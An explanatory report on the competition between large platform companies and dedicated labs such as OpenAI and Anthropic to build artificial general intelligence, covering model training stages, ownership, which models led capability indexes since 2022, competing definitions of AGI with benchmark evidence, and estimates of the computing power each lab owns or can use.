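# Platform companies and frontier AI labs in the race to artificial general intelligence

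## The companies, the goal and the case for the incumbents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, although companies and researchers define it in different ways. Several of the world's largest technology firms are trying to build it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some much younger companies are too, most prominently OpenAI and Anthropic. The older firms own most of the world's AI hardware and earn large profits from advertising, software, retail and cloud services. The younger companies own almost none of the hardware they use, yet one of them has had the strongest model on the market for most of the time since 2022.

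### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available at the time. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes three basic inputs: computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Developers also need skilled researchers, and money to pay for all of these inputs. Work on a frontier model falls into four stages, which overlap in practice.

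The process starts with experiments, in which researchers test ideas about the model's design, data mix or training method on small models before risking a large run. Most of these ideas fail. This stage takes researchers' time and a great deal of compute, spread over many runs that customers never see.

Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. Software feeds it a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of fragments takes a very large and varied body of data and thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

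In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, a second model or a person. This stage therefore needs a supply of hard tasks that can be scored reliably, and it needs compute mainly because the model makes so many attempts.

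Corrigan, writing in May 2025, treated everything after pretraining as "fine-tuning", which typically takes far less compute than training from scratch. That has become less true with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first of them.

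Inference is running the trained model to answer users. It takes chips and electricity for as long as people use the model, and it costs more as the model becomes more popular. Corrigan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about $700,000 a day running the first, free version of ChatGPT. All four stages can draw on the same chips, so a company that uses more of them for inference has fewer for the experiments behind its next model, unless it can get more.

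### The contestants

A platform company, or incumbent, is a company that grew large in search, social media, software, retail or cloud services before the current AI boom. A dedicated lab is a company founded to build advanced AI, with no older business to fund or protect. The table lists the main American competitors in December 2026.

Flagship models change every few months. Anthropic released its current one on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The names of Google's and Meta's models come from a mid-November leaderboard report, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). For Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI, the table gives the newest model in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, which may not be the company's latest release.

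| Lab | Owner | Owner's main income | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Advertising, cloud services | Gemini 4 (versions Carbon and Argon) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Muse Wonder |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Business software, cloud services | Phi-4 (December 2024) in Epoch AI's data |
| Amazon's AI teams | Amazon | Retail, cloud services | Nova Pro (December 2024) in Epoch AI's data |
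| OpenAI | Its non-profit foundation, Microsoft and other investors | ChatGPT subscriptions, paid access to models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Founders (majority of votes), Amazon, Google and other shareholders | Paid access to its Claude models, largely from businesses | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Satellite internet, rocket launches | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) in Epoch AI's data |

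None of the leading models can yet do the job of an ordinary office worker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

China also has both kinds of company. Alibaba, a retail and cloud firm, makes the Qwen models, and the start-up Moonshot makes Kimi. According to IT之家, the best Chinese models were about 40 points behind the leader on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' blind votes.

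SpaceXAI is a mixed case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a dedicated lab, xAI, and later merged it with his rocket and satellite company. The merger gave it a parent with other income. It also effectively took the lab public, as the Chinese business site 钛媒体 observed in *四位掌权者，四种命运*.

DeepMind and OpenAI also blur the line between platform companies and labs. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent lab, and Google bought it in 2014. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in cash and cloud credits. In return, according to Corrigan, it got an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products, the sole right to supply OpenAI's cloud services and a large share of future profits. The two companies have since loosened those terms.

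Two platform companies, Amazon and Google, are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. The filing for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Microsoft, already a shareholder in OpenAI, joined a group of suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026).

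Their shares generally carry no votes, however, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the voting power. Amazon and Google stand to profit from Anthropic's success without directing its research. Control is probably the more useful test for classifying the companies, meaning who decides how many chips the researchers get and what other businesses that person is responsible for. On that test, Google DeepMind belongs with the incumbents despite its origins, and Anthropic is still a dedicated lab.

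### The case for the incumbents

The argument that an incumbent should win runs from what these companies have to what they will build. It has five premises.

1. *Progress depends largely on compute, and the incumbents own most of it.* Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI*, took the success of Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, as fresh evidence that more compute is the most important factor in catching up or moving ahead. Google trained that model on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and so avoided the high margins of the leading chipmaker, Nvidia. Most AI developers rent at least some of their compute. Corrigan puts the joint share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of the world's cloud market.
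2. *They can pay for longer.* An incumbent can lose money on AI for years and cover the loss from its other income, while a start-up has to keep persuading investors. Thompson thinks Google has the resources to fight ChatGPT in a war of attrition.
3. *They have the deeper research record.* Even a hostile account, by Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, credits Google with most of the basic discoveries behind today's language models.
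4. *Their users and data improve their models.* Fortune (2025) pointed to Google's search index, its Android phones and YouTube as sources of data that Google often keeps for itself. Corrigan describes a loop in which more data makes a better product, a better product attracts more users, and those users generate more data.
5. *They can organise all this into the best model.* Google works at every layer, from chips and data centres through models to the phones and search pages that carry them to users. Corrigan argues that this keeps its costs relatively low and leaves other firms with little leverage over it.

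The conclusion is that one of these companies should reach AGI first.

The case for the incumbents depends on the claim that they can organise their compute, money, research and data to produce the best model. Evidence for that claim is also the hardest to find. Corrigan's brief is the fullest statement of the incumbents' advantages, but it is about market power. It argues that the owners of clouds, data and app stores can pick winners and squeeze rivals out. All of that could be true even if one of their own customers trained the best model, and the cloud company would still earn money from that customer.

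The words "one of them" make the conclusion easier to satisfy, since Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can all fail as long as Google succeeds. But the incumbents compete and do not pool their resources, so Google cannot train on Meta's chips or learn from Instagram's users. The best-placed incumbent should therefore be compared with the best-placed lab, because totals for the whole group overstate the difference between those two.

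Forecasters reason from inputs in much this way. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked companies on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research, and used those rankings to pick a likely leader for the end of 2026. FutureSearch thought Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus was probably the best model at the time, ahead of Google's, even though Google had the most hardware and data.

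### The rival case

According to Thompson, OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared Google would win AI. Supporters of the dedicated labs concede that incumbents have more of nearly everything, but argue that focus, speed and the lack of an older business can make up for it.

A focused company depends entirely on having an excellent model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their successors without human involvement. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. No incumbent has staked its survival on that goal. A search or retail company whose model comes third still has its search or retail income.

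The argument from speed is that large firms make decisions slowly. Thompson, who admires Google's resources, worries that its bureaucracy makes it less nimble than OpenAI. Kan and colleagues go much further, calling Google's culture "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid". They report that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google feared for its core business. They are market analysts giving an opinion, and they wrote in August 2026, before Gemini 4 came out.

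The chatbot story is an example of what economists call the replacement effect, in which a firm has less incentive than a newcomer does to introduce a product that would displace the firm's existing profits. Suppose a firm makes 100 a year from search, and a chatbot would make 120 but wipe out the search income. The firm would gain only 20 by launching the chatbot, while a newcomer would gain the full 120.

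Corrigan gives an older example, Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. The monopoly's profits paid for research that led to the semiconductor and the laser. But AT&T kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market because it feared they would undermine its business. Bell Labs supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that rich incumbents can afford deep research but also have reasons to withhold the results.

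The replacement effect weakens once a rival has launched the product. The 100 is then at risk whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent has good reason to follow. Corrigan cites research finding that competition pushes large firms past this reluctance. The effect should therefore have held Google back most before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and on its own it is a poor explanation for any lag in 2026.

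A dedicated lab can lose focus too. In 2025 OpenAI announced a video generator, a web browser, a device and shopping features (The Algorithmic Bridge, *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, 2026). In March 2026 its head of applications called Anthropic's gains among business customers a wake-up call and cancelled the side projects. OpenAI also now has its own business to protect. Thompson put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week in late 2025.

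### Who has led since 2022

Both arguments have to fit what has happened since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. After that, according to The Decoder, the lead passed from one model to another 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, though OpenAI often overtook itself. Epoch AI's September 2026 data show nine changes of lead between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic traded places through 2024. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, lost it to OpenAI 16 days later, and regained it for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Anthropic passed OpenAI in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The margins are often smaller than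 the index's own uncertainty, so the exact days mean little, and other measures give different results. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, which also weighs market share and revenue, describes the advantage passing from OpenAI to Google after the autumn of 2025 and to Anthropic by the spring. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, while Arena's voters put Gemini 4 Carbon first. Still, in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to September 2026, Google was the only platform company to lead Epoch AI's index, for a total of 39 days.

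## What would count as artificial general intelligence

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows which model is ahead, but no score on it is a threshold for AGI. The companies' definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count and which people the system has to match, so a model could meet one definition years before another. Most of the definitions also don't specify how much failure is acceptable, which matters a great deal for the models of late 2026.

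### OpenAI's test of economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a system must work largely on its own and do better than people, not just match them. "Most" is ambiguous because work can be counted by task or by job. If an AI system outperforms people at nine of a job's ten tasks, it passes when work is counted by task but may fail when work is counted by job, because the employer still needs someone for the tenth.

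*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), identifies other gaps. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. The researchers also object that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value. A law or safety rule could therefore delay AGI under the Charter even if the system could do the work. The Charter does not mention physical work, and Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

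OpenAI has also used looser wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" but gives no way to measure this. A 2026 note by chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, described in TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which sounds more like a product than a threshold.

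### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
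| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

From the Competent level up, testers compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. They would compare its English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and weak at a few others. It must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks. A system can qualify by demonstrating its abilities, even if it is never deployed.

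On this grid, Morris and colleagues match the test in OpenAI's Charter to Virtuoso AGI. They match an early definition by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg to Competent AGI, which is two levels lower.

The grid is still unfinished as a test. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks and declined to set the share a system must pass, saying only that it would be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a complaint by the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that generality on the grid is all or nothing. They prefer five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the governance problem that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any later revision all remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the framework. Google could therefore end up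 judging whether it had won the race itself.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and the 1911 test

Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", according to StationLM's podcast summary *Google DeepMind*. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

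According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg would test for AGI by first giving a system a broad suite of tasks that people typically manage. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to the system would spend months looking for an ordinary task it could not do. If they found none, he would count it as AGI. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg conceded that some undiscovered gap might remain, but thought it would make no practical difference if people could not find it with some effort.

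Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In an older interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked for "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board" and the ability to invent hypotheses. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Hassabis and Legg direct with Google's James Manyika, set the same high standard in September 2026. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

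Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The cut-off keeps the answer out of the training data, so success would show that the system had worked out the theory rather than recalled it.

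It is a strange test of general intelligence, though, because almost no human could pass it. A system could fail it and still meet a minimal definition of AGI. Passing would show brilliance in one branch of physics but leave ordinary abilities untested. A system might also fail because it had too little training text, since what survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what frontier models now learn from.

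### Tests of separate abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which draws on a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. They reject earnings as a measure, including the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a product like the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

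GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, and 6 for hearing. It scored 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 for speed, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from one day to the next.

Developers work around that last weakness by letting a model take in very long documents at once or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are costly and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

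The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were several generations behind the current models.

Google DeepMind published a newer framework of its own in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to the AI system and a large sample of people under the same conditions, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

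It matters a great deal which people a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Many people with a secondary education cannot do calculus, so a system could beat the median adult at mathematics and still be far below the median mathematician.

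Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would amount to AGI. They say a system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real-world contexts. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing.

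### What late-2026 models can and cannot do

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. In mathematical research, the best systems have therefore done what the 99th percentile of skilled adults could not. But according to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results. This reliance on humans counts against the systems under the Charter, which requires high autonomy, and under Hassabis's requirement that systems invent their own hypotheses.

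The same generation of models still makes mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 simple questions. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. The paper reports two main figures. Single-try accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistent accuracy is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

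The table gives both figures for the five most consistent models and for Anthropic's flagship, along with consistent accuracy on two kinds of question.

| Model | Single try | Consistent | Consistent, mathematics and algorithms | Consistent, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
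| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The top five models average 86% on consistency. Some drop from single-try accuracy is expected, because each model has 16 chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-6.2 Astra, with a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, made its errors at random, it would get 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It managed 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

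Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudge positions and directions, or miscount objects, often by one. Extra reasoning barely reduces these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistent accuracy rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model misses a detail that the question has changed, and solves the well-known version of the puzzle or accepts a false premise.

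People showed nearly the opposite pattern. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A model's success on questions people find hard is therefore poor evidence that it can answer questions people find easy.

The exam shows that someone looking for a weak point in a leading model can still find one quickly, which is enough to reject a claim under Legg's procedure. It does not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the single-try score of every model in the table. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeated tries or on the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Their choice of questions also favours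 people, because at least one earlier model had got each question wrong and at least three out of four people had solved it.

The ban on tools may also affect scores. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture might do better if it could write a program to enlarge and search the image. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system as a customer gets it, including built-in tools. They admit that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends partly on the software around it.

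### Averages and minimums

Because the profile is uneven, it matters how a definition combines results. Suppose two models take tests of ten abilities, and each score is the percentage of people the model beats. Model A scores 99 on nine abilities and 9 on the tenth. Model B scores 60 on all ten.

Model A averages (9 × 99 + 9) / 10 = 90 and Model B averages 60, so A is far ahead by that measure. By the minimum, B leads 60 to 9. B is also the only one above the median on every ability, a pattern that Burnell and colleagues associate with good performance in many real-world contexts. *Levels of AGI* uses the minimum over most tasks, so A's one low score may not count. If "most" means nine out of ten, and the people in the comparison all have the relevant skills, A rates as Virtuoso and B only as Competent.

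Critics of Hendrycks and colleagues have focused on their use of an average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that great strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions could be generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

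A definition of AGI based on overall strength would suit Anthropic better than one based on the weakest ability. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index but came ninth out of 18 for consistency on *Humanity's First Exam*. Refusals and cut-off answers explain only a little of that ranking, since the model would still have come eighth if Kelly and colleagues had counted them as correct.

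### The definitions applied

In the table, "nearly met" means the leading models pass most of the tests researchers have run but are still known to fail at some ordinary tasks.

| Definition | Requirement | Evidence in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Level of an unskilled human on a wide range of tasks | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Met |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Far above it in mathematics, but short of Epoch AI's staff standard on real work | Nearly met |
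| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks people typically do, with no weak point that testers can find | 96–98% on simple questions in one try, with some persistent visual failures | Nearly met |
| Burnell and colleagues' median profile | Above the median adult on all ten faculties | No published profile of a real system | Not measured |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | 100% across ten domains | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Unmet |
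| OpenAI's Charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | None of six models met Epoch AI's staff standard, and people still direct the mathematical research | Unmet |
| Hassabis's full range, Legg's full AGI | All human cognitive abilities, including exceptional ones | Proofs of famous problems, but uneven performance elsewhere | Unmet |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | General relativity from 1911 knowledge | Current models have learned later physics, so they cannot take it | Unmet |

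Competent AGI is the level on which the verdict is most debatable. Someone who counts tasks generously could argue that the best models have already reached it, and a few people made a similar claim for the chatbots of 2023. Morris and colleagues rejected that claim, arguing that a system that is not reliably correct does not perform well enough, however wide its range. Models are far more reliable now, but Hong's trial at Epoch AI suggests that they still fall short of an ordinary skilled employee at office work, which makes up a large share of the cognitive tasks that people do.

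Some of the companies may be pursuing a goal other than AGI. In its stock market filing, Anthropic puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of its plans, and Altman and Pachocki's note lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI that can do all of AI research and development by itself as a separate category, which could arrive before or after AGI. Such a system might determine who wins the race even if it were very bad at simple tasks such as counting mugs.

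### How near the company leaders say it is

Google DeepMind's leaders have given the most specific dates. In a December 2025 interview, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later. On 25 November 2026, he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two months earlier, he had told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although the DeepMind Institute, in its launch essay, expected the remaining gaps "to be closed soon".

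Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026 that AGI could come by 2028 or perhaps 2029, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported. Legg's 2025 timetable would have put full AGI in the early 2030s. Hassabis also sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does, so they disagree by more than the dates suggest.

OpenAI's leaders have set a narrower target. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to do a significant portion of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. OpenAI could meet this target without building AGI as its Charter defines it, because AI research is only a small part of economically valuable work.

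All of these people have an interest in seeming close, because their companies need investors and staff, but their record is better than that might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. Events they had expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched in the same proportion, the range would run from 2028 to about 2035. But Todd's rule comes from short-range forecasts, and it may not hold for a goal that each forecaster defines differently.

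Other researchers expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a harder target than minimal AGI, so Erdil and Legg could both be right.

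## Computing power owned and computing power available to the lab

The incumbents own most of the compute, and the case for them begins with the premise that progress depends largely on it. But a lab builds its models with the compute it can use, and at Google and Meta that is far less than the parent company owns.

Arguments about the race often mix up four quantities:

- *Compute owned* is all the AI chips that belong to a company, whoever uses them.
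- *Compute available to the lab* is the chips that the lab can use for its research and to run its models, whether its parent owns them or the lab rents them from a cloud company.
- *Research compute* is the part of the lab's compute that goes to experiments and training, and not to inference.
- *Compute in one training run* is the total arithmetic that goes into a single model.

The labs rank differently on these measures. SpaceXAI, for instance, had the least available compute of the five largest American labs at the end of 2025, yet it carried out the largest publicly known training run.

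### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). According to its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip's H100e is the maximum number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the 1,979 trillion that Nvidia's H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 H100e. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training and less so for inference. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

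Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its TPUs supplied about three quarters of that. Epoch AI calculated that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

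These estimates rely mainly on chip makers' sales, and a chip can sit in a warehouse or a half-finished data centre for months after it is sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at about 16 million if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI also counts every TPU as Google's, which worked for 2025 but will overstate Google's holdings as outside customers start to buy the chips.

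### What the labs could use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute that five labs could use for research, training and inference. The table gives the medians in millions of H100e, with 90% intervals for December 2025. The 2024 figures come from the accompanying methodology, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Lab | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 90% interval, Dec 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
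|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Electrical power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share for the lab |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Electrical power as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share for the lab |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about two large sites |

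Google owned about three times as much compute as any of these labs could use, but its own lab, DeepMind, probably came second in available compute. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's 4.98 million H100e, or 3.42 million, was running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mostly through businesses using Gemini, and 57% of the half Google kept. That averages 46% of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100e. By the same estimates, other cloud work, mostly for outside customers, used about 1.1 million, and search, advertising and the rest of Google's products used about 0.7 million.

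Epoch AI says the two percentages for DeepMind's share involve "significant guesswork", and they are the main reason the interval is so wide. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with Google's cloud business using half, because adding the compute that runs Gemini for consumers would leave almost nothing for Google's other products.

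Meta's AI lab competes for chips mainly with the company's core business. Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, are now large AI models, and they support more than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and that its lab got 52% of that capacity, plus a small amount of rented capacity. The evidence for the 52% is thin, consisting mainly of analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast, SemiAnalysis's models, and Meta's statement in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to the core business. Epoch AI calls its range "pretty rough".

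The Anthropic estimate has a different weakness, because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and OpenAI had a reason to understate that number. Epoch AI therefore widened its range and looked for other evidence. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e, and a second site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. Those figures are consistent with a total above 1 million, since Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere. Anthropic's cloud spending is harder to reconcile with the estimate. It was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while Anthropic's power capacity, according to the memo, was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip.

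The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also cover slightly different things. Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models to their own customers, which make up roughly 10% of it. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft, which might add as much as 25%.

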